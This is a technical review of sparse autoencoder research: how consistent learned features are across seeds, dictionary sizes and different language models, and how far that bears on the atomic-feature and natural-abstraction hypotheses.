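At an L0 of 64, HierarchicalTopK raised the stable share by 19 percentage points over TopK, but explained less variance (0.876). Interpolating between the TopK rows gives a stable share of about 58% for a TopK SAE that explains the same amount of variance, so poorer reconstruction accounts for only about 5 of the 19 points.

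ReLU SAEs were even more stable but reconstructed less well. The stability gap again persists at similar reconstruction. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explained about the same variance as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32, and 76% of its latents were stable, compared with 62% for TopK. But it had almost three times as many active latents. The comparison between JumpReLU and TopK is the closest to fair, because JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80. JumpReLU's share of stable latents was 10 percentage points higher, and it had a third as many unstable ones.

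Other studies disagree about ReLU SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) note that Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs less dependent on the seed than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent in the settings they selected. Different numbers of dead latents may explain part of this disagreement.

### Less splitting, or fewer ties?

These gains would support the splitting explanation if the more stable SAEs also split and absorbed less. The comparison on GPT-2 includes no measure of either, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. An L1 penalty rewards absorption, as Chanin and colleagues proved for a family of SAEs, yet the ReLU SAEs with this penalty were the most stable. Two runs can still agree closely if they absorb the same cases.

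HierarchicalTopK may even encourage composition. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a TopK SAE with nine latents and two active at a time could reconstruct every input exactly with either six separate latents or nine combined ones. HierarchicalTopK also requires a good reconstruction from the strongest latent alone. With only that latent, the separate solution leaves an error of 1 on every input, while the combined solution leaves none. The added requirement therefore favours the combined solution, so seeds should agree more, but on composite latents.

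Gerasimov and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that extra constraints leave fewer solutions of nearly equal quality. This also fits the effect of L0, since fewer active latents gave higher stability but worse reconstruction. Lim and colleagues saw an extreme case in Pythia-70M. With 64 or 128 active latents, agreement rose along an S-shaped curve as training continued, but with 256 it stayed near zero at every training length they tried.

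Gerasimov and colleagues also reduced instability by giving more weight to errors along directions in which the activations vary little. This change doesn't target splitting, and it made ordinary reconstruction substantially worse.

An L1 penalty doesn't remove every tie, however, as the rotations in the earlier circle example showed.

### Tying directions to the data

Archetypal SAEs restrict the solutions in another way. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, with no negative weights. The reference points are the centres of clusters that the k-means algorithm finds in the network's activations. A relaxed version allows a small departure from this average:

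$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $D$ is a decoder direction, and each row of $C$ is a reference point. The weights in each row of $W$ sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ holds the departures, which are limited in size.

On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, matched latents from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for TopK. Both explained about 89% of the variance. Fel and colleagues attributed the difference to the constraint, which keeps directions close to real data.

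Brzozowski and Chung found another cause in the code. Every run used the same reference points and began with each latent placed exactly on one of them, so the two dictionaries were identical before training started. Only the encoders and the order of the data differed. To separate the constraint from the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung also gave ordinary TopK SAEs the shared start:

| SAE | DINOv2: matched cosine | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: matched cosine | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
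|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

With a shared start, TopK SAEs agreed more than archetypal ones and also reconstructed better, so the constraint was not needed for high agreement.

They then trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random starts and tracked each latent's distance (1 minus cosine similarity) to its nearest neighbour in the other run. After 50 million tokens, the average distance had fallen to about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK. The runs still converged under the archetypal constraint, but more slowly than without it.

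They also object that the cosine can be misleading when activations have a large average vector, because cluster centres then all point partly in that direction and look alike. The average cosine between different centres was 0.36 in Pythia-160M and 0.30 in DINOv2, and subtracting the average vector reduced it to about zero. Fel and colleagues wrote that they standardised the data, which would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The offset can't explain the effect of the shared start, because the comparison in the table uses centred activations.

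The critique rests on one layer of one language model and, for DINOv2, on images of a single class, rabbits. Brzozowski and Chung did not tune the settings, and longer training could change the order. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text but could not get competitive reconstruction.

In a separate paper, *Aligned training*, Brzozowski and Chung report that a different constraint does improve both agreement between seeds and reconstruction. It fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. Every SAE in the family from the absorption proof already satisfies this constraint, whether it absorbs fully or not at all. The constraint therefore doesn't discourage absorption within that family, so the improved agreement probably has another cause.

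### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried selecting recurring latents after training. They pooled the latents of up to 96 SAEs, discarding any whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across runs. They then built new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from the pool and trained them briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

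Dictionaries built from the latents that recurred most often explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents, even with a modest number of source runs. Dictionaries built from the latents that recurred least often reconstructed worse than a randomly initialised SAE given the same brief training.

But the procedure selects latents for agreement across runs and then trains too briefly for most of them to move far, so it doesn't show that independent runs would converge on this dictionary. With further training, some of the selected latents moved towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

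Pooling also changes granularity. In the earlier base64 example, the three narrow latents have decoder cosines of 0.80 with each other, so the pool would keep only one of them. Removing finer divisions could explain some of the pooled dictionary's stability, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not measure splitting or absorption in that dictionary.

### A cleaner test

C2R would suit a clean experiment because researchers can vary its penalty strength. As Jin and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5, absorption fell steadily while reconstruction stayed about the same. They have already trained five seeds at one setting, so matching latents between those runs, and between runs of the BatchTopK baseline, would give a preliminary answer without new training.

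A full test would train several seeds at each penalty strength on the same network, layer and text, until agreement stopped rising. Dictionary size, L0, reconstruction and the number of dead latents would have to be equal across penalty strengths. Each seed would need independent starting weights for both the encoder and decoder. The order of the data should be either fixed in every condition or varied in every condition, since Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, kept it fixed while changing the initial weights, whereas Fel and colleagues varied it while keeping the initial decoder the same.

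An experiment to test this would measure absorption, splitting and agreement between seeds in the same SAEs. It would compare agreement with the level expected by chance, because a penalty that spreads the directions out changes that level. If splitting causes the disagreement, agreement should rise as splitting falls, mainly in the feature families that different seeds had divided differently. A simpler explanation is that the penalty raises agreement by leaving fewer solutions to choose from. A control could test this by using a constraint that leaves absorption and splitting unchanged. If agreement rose just as much in the control, the simpler explanation would account for the gain.

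## Is there one list of features that larger dictionaries gradually recover?

Two dictionaries of different sizes could contain different features because each covers a different portion of one fixed list. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg propose that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms, and that larger SAEs recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. If they are right, much of the variation between dictionaries comes from having too few latents, or too few active at once, and it should shrink as both numbers rise.

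### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The theory starts from one postulate. The network has $M$ atoms with directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$, and every activation vector is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

The strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of $2K$ or fewer of them comes close to cancelling out. Two different sets of strengths, each with at most $K$ above zero, then can't produce the same vector, because the difference between them involves at most $2K$ directions.

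Suppose another dictionary of the same kind also reproduces every activation vector exactly. Peng and colleagues proved that it must have at least $K$ active latents on some input, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ latents in total. If it has the same $M$ and $K$ as the atoms, it must be identical to them apart from the order. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapted compares only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

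For almost every choice of directions, a smaller dictionary needs many more active latents. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, an exact dictionary 10% smaller than the list of atoms would need more than 300 active latents on some inputs.

The proof requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur in many different proportions. Varied proportions matter because they remove the advantage of combined latents. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, combined latents such as "blue square" worked only because colour and shape always had equal strength. If blue has a strength of 0.2 and square has 0.9, a "blue square" latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.245, while two separate latents leave none.

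Real features don't meet the other half of this requirement, because some combinations are impossible. A child feature never occurs without its parent, and a token can't be both a comma and a full stop. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network with such features.

### What a smaller dictionary recovers

A real SAE probably has fewer latents than there are atoms, and it always leaves some error. For this case Peng and colleagues proved what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ latents then has a close match for atom $i$, in both its direction and the inputs on which it fires, whenever

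$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ falls and more atoms meet the condition.

The principle needs several assumptions beyond the postulate:

- Exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input, in widely varying proportions.
- Each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom.
- Training gets the reconstruction error to within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible error for $m$ latents.
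- The SAE allows the right number of active latents, $K$.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms that a dictionary is certain to recover grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the dictionary's size only doubles that number. The constant $C$ is a bigger obstacle. In the proof, it grows so fast with $K$ that it exceeds $10^{3000}$ when $K$ is 32, so the guarantee applies only if the atoms without a latent practically never occur. A sharper proof might lower the constant, and SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. But evidence for a fixed list in real networks has to come from experiments.

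### Parents and children

A third theorem extends the principle to families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has one latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child.

The theorem doesn't determine the directions of the child latents. If $p$ and $c$ are the directions of the parent and child, and $z_p$ and $z_c$ are their strengths, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

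$$z_p\,p + z_c\,c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

Both sides use two latents that fire on the same inputs. Two SAEs could therefore both satisfy the theorem and still have child latents with low decoder cosine similarity.

A negative $\lambda$ would give the absorbing SAEs from Chanin and colleagues' proof, where the parent's latent weakens whenever the child is present. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child is sometimes much stronger than its parent. A negative $\lambda$ would then make the parent latent's activation negative. In the earlier absorption example, both strengths were always 1, so nothing prevented absorption. Whether large dictionaries keep their parent latents therefore depends on how strengths vary in real networks, and the theorem only makes an assumption about that.

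The theory also explains why splitting might be temporary. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for pets. That latent mixes the directions for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and fires on all of them. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet and cat" and one for "pet and dog", so no latent fires on every pet. With three, the dictionary can have one latent for each atom, and the general "pet" latent returns. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale splitting, because the general latent disappears only at middle sizes.

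Training favours the parent's return only if the strengths vary and the SAE allows enough active latents. If all strengths are equal, the combined latents are sparser and just as accurate, as with the coloured shapes.

### Which latents persist as the dictionary grows

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 latents. They raised the number of active latents, $k$, from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

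For each pair of dictionaries, they matched as many latents as possible one-to-one, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. Of the 4,096 latents in the fourth-smallest dictionary, 72.6% were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When they matched latents by activation correlation instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

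Control experiments on Gemini show how much of the loss comes from other causes:

| Latents | Matched in a second seed | Matched after raising $k$ to 128 | Persistent in all larger dictionaries | Persistent if the smaller dictionary has $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

With 32,768 latents, changing only the seed left almost half without a match, and going to larger dictionaries left few more unmatched. With 4,096 latents, changing only $k$ eliminated as many matches as going through all five larger dictionaries. Dictionary size was therefore not the main source of disagreement in these cases. The last column also shows that the 70% figure depends partly on the chosen values of $k$.

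The number of persistent latents rose from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 across the three rows, as the theory predicts. Gerasimov and colleagues saw a similar pattern between seeds in language models. Common latents were also more likely to persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time.

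As a baseline, Peng and colleagues clustered the embeddings with k-means. Larger SAEs had about as many common latents as smaller ones and added many rare ones, whereas the k-means clusters all became smaller. Part of this contrast is inevitable because k-means assigns every text to exactly one cluster, so the average cluster must shrink as the number of clusters grows.

### Different training text

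The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different text share the atoms common to both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of their datasets, such as one with Wikipedia material and one without. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match, depending on the pair of mixtures. The earlier experiments on GPT-2 with different training text found only 6–29%. One mixture contained all the others, and this overlap may have raised the upper end of the range.

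The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. At most 15% of these directions matched between mixtures, and the median was 1%. Similar data therefore don't guarantee matching directions. But PCA directions can rotate with small changes in the data, so this baseline is easy to beat. An embedding model with random weights would be a stronger baseline, because it would show how many matches depend on what the model learned.

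### Do parent features return?

For the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels:

- the first letter and first two letters of English words, with 26 and 216 categories
- the continents and countries of cities, with 6 and 87 categories
- the biological classification of species from kingdom to genus, with 499 categories

For each category, they chose the single latent and activation threshold that best identified its members on half the data, then measured its F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Large dictionaries therefore had latents for both general and specific categories.

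They also found parents that disappeared and came back. This table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "starts with a" fired in Gemini SAEs:

| Latents | $k$ | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the general latent. The largest dictionary also had such latents, but its general latent fired on nearly all the words.

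Dictionary size alone can't explain this recovery, because $k$ had also quadrupled. When Peng and colleagues set $k$ to 128 in the smaller dictionaries, the parent no longer disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 mixes features.

The hierarchy test has two other weaknesses. For cities, no dictionary of any size reliably identified the continent unless the embedded text included a question, such as which continent the city is in. Peng and colleagues also reported no baseline for these scores, which would be useful because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that simple random baselines scored competitively with trained SAEs on four standard measures. According to Shi and colleagues, the directions in some of those baselines barely moved from their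 random starting values. Such directions would not match across independent runs, so persistence is better evidence of learned structure than a high score.

### What a match at 0.7 can show

A persistent latent need not be an atom. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 share only 49% of their squared length. In the coloured shapes example, a "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with a latent for "blue" alone. The "blue square" latent in a small dictionary would therefore count as persistent even if every larger dictionary split it into separate latents for "blue" and "square".

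Decoder cosines can also miss the splitting that the theory is meant to explain. In the "starts with a" example, the middle dictionary's general latent pointed almost entirely along the largest dictionary's general direction, with a fitted weight of 0.92. The two would almost certainly match at a cosine threshold of 0.7, although one fired on about a third of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" and the other on nearly all of them. The activation-based figures, around 60–66%, are therefore a better test of whether a latent keeps its meaning.

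Latents could also persist across dictionary sizes because of the training text. The largest Gemini dictionary had a latent for a sentence template that lists the calories in a food, and another for a standard note about recommended daily values. Text like this is common in the question-and-answer datasets that Peng and colleagues used, so any SAE trained on them can reduce its loss by learning it. A latent that reappears at every size must reliably reduce the loss, but it could do so without being a basic unit of the network.

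The predictions also fit weaker theories. Common content contributes more to the reconstruction error than rare content, so we would expect SAEs to represent common content consistently even if no exact list of atoms exists. A latent that stays whole when the dictionary has enough latents and active slots to split it would be evidence for atoms in particular.

### Embeddings and internal activations

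Most SAE research studies a language model's internal activations, which describe one token at one layer, whereas a text embedding summarises a whole text. Developers train embedding models to give related texts similar vectors, which may favour clear directions for topics. The embedding is also the model's output, so no later layers process it and a researcher can't test whether the model uses an atom in further computation. For Nemotron, the SAEs' training text came from the datasets that its developers had used to fine-tune it.

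Peng and colleagues describe the residual stream as a natural next test. Existing results suggest that persistence would carry over to it better than the recovery of parents would. In GPT-2, most latents in a small SAE had a match in an SAE four times as large, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption throughout Gemma Scope.

### Latents that break into others

Peng and colleagues use the term "molecule" for a latent that combines several atoms. One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. A weighted sum of 17 latents from the largest dictionary closely matched its direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The five latents with the largest positive weights each had a narrower meaning.

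The meta-SAE experiments suggest the opposite, since the "Einstein" latent in a large dictionary broke into parts that resembled the latents of a small one. According to the atomic theory, a latent like this is a molecule that survives because the SAE allows too few active latents. This is plausible for the SAEs in those experiments, which had an L0 of about 40. Peng and colleagues give the same explanation for Anthropic's large SAEs, in which the latents for places in San Francisco have similar directions.

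If they are right, the overlap should disappear when the SAE has enough latents and enough active slots. Among the latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between different directions dropped from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. But $k$ also doubled, so this comparison can't separate the two causes either. Training meta-SAEs on dictionaries with several values of $k$ would be a more direct test. The shared parts explain 55% of each direction for GPT-2, and that percentage should fall as $k$ rises.

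The examples are also somewhat circular. To break molecules into atoms, Peng and colleagues used the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, which they acknowledge is only an approximation. Those latents might break up further in a larger dictionary.

### A test with known features

Researchers who use synthetic data know the list of features and can check whether an SAE finds it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built inputs from 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature occurred on 1 in 32 inputs, so about eight were active per input, with strengths between 1 and 2. In some settings, some or all of the features formed parent-child pairs, in which the child occurred only with its parent.

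The SAEs used ReLU activations and an L1 penalty. In the main experiment, Plascencia trained 20 of them in each of ten settings, nine with 256 latents and one with 512. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible assignments (0.42%) met this standard, and no SAE recovered the whole list, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

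Most latents weren't close to matching a feature. The median cosine between a feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, whereas the closest of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions would typically reach about 0.34.

Splitting, where two latents match the same feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, occurred only with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs. Those runs covered a single setting, but the pattern held in 3,300 more runs that used a faster training method and covered 165 settings and three dictionary sizes. The larger dictionary also raised the share of features recovered from 0.1% to 3.6% when nothing else changed. The atomic theory would suggest such an increase, but over 96% of the list was still unrecovered.

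No latent merged a parent feature with its child, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. However, a mathematical result for two features predicts that the dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains a merged latent. Plascencia concludes that theories about the best possible dictionary do not necessarily describe trained SAEs.

### Why the theorem does not apply

These data satisfy the main part of the postulate, since every input is an exact sum of a few features from a fixed list. But the recovery principle doesn't apply to the trained SAEs, because their codes weren't sparse. The SAEs had between 75 and 123 latents active on an average input, counting every activation above a tiny threshold. When more latents are active than there are dimensions, here 64, an SAE can reconstruct an input well without identifying the features in it.

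Peng and colleagues ran simulations too, and in theirs 92–99% of latents persisted by activation at the main setting. The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Peng and colleagues | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 512 | 64 |
| Known features | 3,072 or 4,096 | 256 |
| Active features per input | 8 | About 8, fewer with nested pairs |
| SAE type | TopK with $k = 8$ | ReLU with L1 |
| Interference, relative to a feature's average strength | About 14% | Up to about 36% |

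The last row estimates how much the other active features interfere with a reading along one feature's direction. This interference is higher in Plascencia's data because eight random directions overlap more in 64 dimensions than in 512.

Interference matters because an SAE reads its latents with one linear map and a simple cutoff, whereas the recovery principle allows any method of choosing the active latents. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that a network can represent features linearly even when no linear map can read them back. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. The growth is roughly linear for methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each input.

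At the setting Plascencia tested, doubling the number of updates barely raised the median cosine, from 0.727 to 0.729. A stronger penalty or a TopK rule might help more, since the largest penalty weight was only 0.01 while features had strengths of 1 to 2. Running a TopK SAE with $k = 8$ on the same data would show how much of the failure comes from the dense codes.

The experiment therefore challenges the assumption that training gets close enough to the best sparse dictionary for the recovery principle to apply, but it doesn't refute the principle itself. In a real network, low reconstruction error can't confirm this assumption, and the correct $K$ is unknown.

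### Smith's argument against the strong hypothesis

Lewis Smith questioned whether a complete list exists. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that networks represent many features as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent essentially all features this way. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative. Both claims predict that researchers will find many linear features, so finding them does little to support the strong claim.

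In the comments on the post, Smith defined an atom as a direction with a specific function in the model. The strong hypothesis implies that researchers can usefully describe any mechanism in the network in terms of atoms. A structure that clearly serves a function but doesn't fit this description would count against the hypothesis. His example was a paper on features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. He also treated linearity and interpretability as separate questions, since a network could use linear features that people can't understand. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis is wrong.

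The atomic theory meets Smith's request for a testable version of the strong hypothesis, because its postulate is precise enough to yield predictions. But the tests mostly support the weak claim. Many directions reappeared across dictionary sizes and training texts, but more than a quarter of the latents in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, and about half or more in those of 32,768, did not persist. The theory attributes these to rare atoms, molecules or an unsuitable $k$. Until someone can measure $M$ and $K$ independently, the theory can explain almost any amount of disagreement this way.

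Peng and colleagues also reply to the argument from curved features. They selected twelve latents for months from their largest Gemini dictionary, and the activations of these latents alone reproduced a loop for the days of the year, which shows that a fixed list can describe a curve. But twelve latents would trace the same loop if they were only tiles along a continuous shape, as in the work on concept manifolds. Distinguishing these two explanations would require testing whether the network's later computation uses the months as separate units or the position on the loop, and an embedding model's output has no later computation to examine.

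## What follows for claims that different models learn the same abstractions?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is about different systems, but most of the evidence so far comes from repeated analyses of one network. Whether a mismatch between two models counts against the hypothesis depends on how much agreement it requires. It might require that the models have the same list of concepts, that they arrange their concepts in the same hierarchy, or only that a concept in one model can be recovered from the other.

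### Lists, hierarchies and recoverable concepts

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divided the hypothesis into separate claims after discussing it with Wentworth. Three of them bear on granularity:

- Most cognitive systems learn subsets of one relatively small set of abstractions.
- This set is roughly discrete.
- General-purpose systems can in principle learn any abstraction in the set, although larger systems may track things in more detail than smaller ones can.

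Under the first claim, two systems don't need the same list of abstractions. One may track how fast a gear turns and the other its temperature. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would learn it from very few examples.

None of the claims requires a shared hierarchy either. A computer chip can be described well as moving electrons at one level and as an idealised logical circuit at another. Two systems could use different levels without contradicting the hypothesis, just as Wentworth allowed for some people having one notion of snow and others having seventeen.

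But recoverability alone is too weak a test of whether two systems share abstractions. Suppose one system tracks a gear's rotational speed $\omega$ and its temperature $T$, while another tracks $\omega + T$ and $\omega - T$. Half the sum of the second system's numbers is $\omega$ and half their difference is $T$, so the systems hold the same information. Chan, Lang and Jenner nevertheless regard arbitrary mixtures of rotation and temperature as unnatural, because smoothly changing the mixing weights would produce a continuum of alternatives. They expect some ambiguity between systems with different goals or environments, but not enough for natural abstractions to blend into each other.

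The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a finer or coarser division of punctuation, but not with a network that itself uses a rotated set of axes mixing unrelated concepts. An SAE can also produce mixtures that the network doesn't use, through composition or hedging, and these aren't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

### Separate dictionaries for separate models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality* (Lan and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Universality* (Junxuan Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs across language models. According to *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), this approach pairs the latents of separately trained SAEs by activation correlation, requires a shared tokenizer, and finds partners for only a minority of latents. Splitting lowers these correlations, so a low share of paired latents could come from differences in the SAEs' granularity as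 well as differences between the models.

Ognev and colleagues made a similar comparison and added a baseline from a single model. They used four small language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Because each model has its own tokenizer, they cut each text into short windows that contain the same characters for all four models, and recorded the activations at the end of each window. Every SAE had 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time. They matched each latent to the most strongly correlated latent in the other SAE, and allowed several latents to share a match.

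| What they matched | Median best correlation |
|---|---|
| Single activation dimensions of two models, without SAEs | 0.14 |
| Latents of SAEs trained on two different models | 0.45 |
| Latents of SAEs trained on one model with different seeds | 0.77 |

Different seeds account for the drop in correlation from 1 to 0.77, a figure that comes from a single pair of SAEs on Qwen3, but not for the further drop to 0.45. The models may represent different things. Granularity could also contribute, since a latent that corresponds to five equal parts in the other dictionary would have a best correlation of about 0.45.

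Giving all the SAEs the same size and sparsity doesn't rule this out. Song and colleagues found that an SAE uses disproportionately many latents for common content, and the same should hold for content that contributes more to the activations. If code contributes a larger share of one model's activations than another's, the first model's SAE will probably divide code more finely and something else more coarsely. The two dictionaries would differ in granularity on almost every topic, despite having the same number of latents.

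Ognev and colleagues also fitted a linear map directly from one model's activations to another's. On average, it explained 61% of the variance on new text. The models therefore share a lot of content, regardless of how an SAE divides it. But a linear map can't show whether they divide that content into the same concepts, because it would fit perfectly even if one model represented $\omega$ and $T$ and the other represented $\omega + T$ and $\omega - T$.

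### One dictionary for four models

A researcher can avoid matching by training one dictionary for several models. SharedSAE trains a separate encoder and decoder for each of four models, but numbers the latents the same way in all of them. For each window of text, it scales the four sets of activations to the same norm, adds them up, and keeps the same 128 latents for every model, those with the largest sums. In half of the training steps, the encoder of one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four instead.

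Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m} E(x_m,\hat{x}_m) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'} E(x_{m'},\hat{x}_{m\to m'})$$

where $N$ is the number of models and $E$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation vector. The left-hand sum covers each model's reconstruction of its own activations. In the right-hand sum, $\hat{x}_{m\to m'}$ is a reconstruction of model $m'$ from the latent activations of model $m$.

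When each model's encoder selected latents independently, the median correlation for the same latent in two models was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for the best matches between separate SAEs on the same text. On average, all four encoders selected the same 59 of their 128 latents, compared with about 3 for randomly permuted latents of similar frequency. The shared dictionary explained about 97% as much variance as separate SAEs did.

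When models share one dictionary, one model can't have a single punctuation latent where another has three. Ognev and colleagues also tried to predict one model's latents from weighted combinations of many latents in another. These predictions were slightly worse than using the latent with the same number, which suggests that little mismatch in granularity remained for combinations to correct.

However, part of the agreement comes from the training. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly optimises two of their three criteria: that the models use the same latents, and that those latents fire with correlated strength. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, setting $\lambda$ to zero lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70, while each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed. Even the 0.70 is not independent evidence, because the models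 still had to share a selection of latents during training.

The result therefore shows that one division of concepts can serve four models almost as well as four separate divisions, but not that the models would arrive at that division independently. Many solutions give an SAE nearly the same loss, so making four SAEs settle on the same one may increase the loss only slightly.

Adding a model after the dictionary has been trained is a stronger test. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze the latents, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model had no influence on how the dictionary divided concepts, yet the frozen dictionary explained 97–98% as much of its variance as its own SAE did. Its latents also correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start. Because the new encoder learned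 partly by copying the other models' selections, these results show that the information is readily available in the fourth model's activations, but an SAE trained on that model alone might still divide it differently.

A count of shared latents can exceed the number of shared concepts. The shared dictionary has two latents for the word "United", and because every model inherits both, one concept counts as two agreements. The relations between latents also agree less across models than the latents themselves do. Similarities among decoder directions in one model matched those in another with a score of only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement and shuffled latents score 0. Models that share individual latents could therefore still differ in the families built from similar directions. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which doesn't require a common hierarchy.

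Ognev and colleagues separately measured each latent's effect on the output. These scores had an average correlation of 0.48 between models, which they interpret as partial agreement in how the models use the latents.

They also found that a small sample can make shared latents look specific to one model. When they increased the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 positions, only 22% of the latents that had seemed specific to one model still did. Several models used another 36%, and the remaining 42% fired too rarely to classify.

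### A common space before the dictionary

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, aligned the models before training the SAE. They mapped the activations of four models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) into a common space of 3,072 dimensions. They trained the mappings for accurate reconstruction within and between models, and added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the points that different models produce for the same text and pushes apart the points for different texts. They then trained one SAE with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, on the pooled points.

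Agreement was measured by the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. It was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of models. An overlap of 0.6 means that about 24 of the 32 latents active in each model were the same.

The overlap here comes mostly from the alignment. If two models' points for a text are close together, almost any encoder will activate similar latents for both, whether or not the models divide concepts in the same way. A fifth model, OLMo, had overlaps in the same range although the SAE was never trained on it. But Kim and colleagues had fitted OLMo's map into the common space by moving its points towards the average of the other four models' points, so the overlap mostly measures how well that map worked. Testing an SAE with random weights in the common space would show how much overlap comes from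 closeness alone.

Kim and colleagues give an overlap of about 0.001 for random sets of latents, but this baseline is too low if some latents fire much more often than others. For SharedSAE, four random selections would almost never share a latent if all latents were equally common, but permutations that preserve frequency gave about 3 shared latents.

A shared dictionary does not remove every effect of splitting either. If it contains several similar latents for commas, a small difference between two points could activate one comma latent for Llama and another for Qwen3, which would count as a disagreement when the overlap is calculated. Agreement also varied between latents. Kim and colleagues describe two examples, a latent for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities. For each, the sets of texts that activated it most strongly in different models had overlaps above 0.8. They chose both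 from a high-agreement group, and the median overlap among 590 latents was 0.57.

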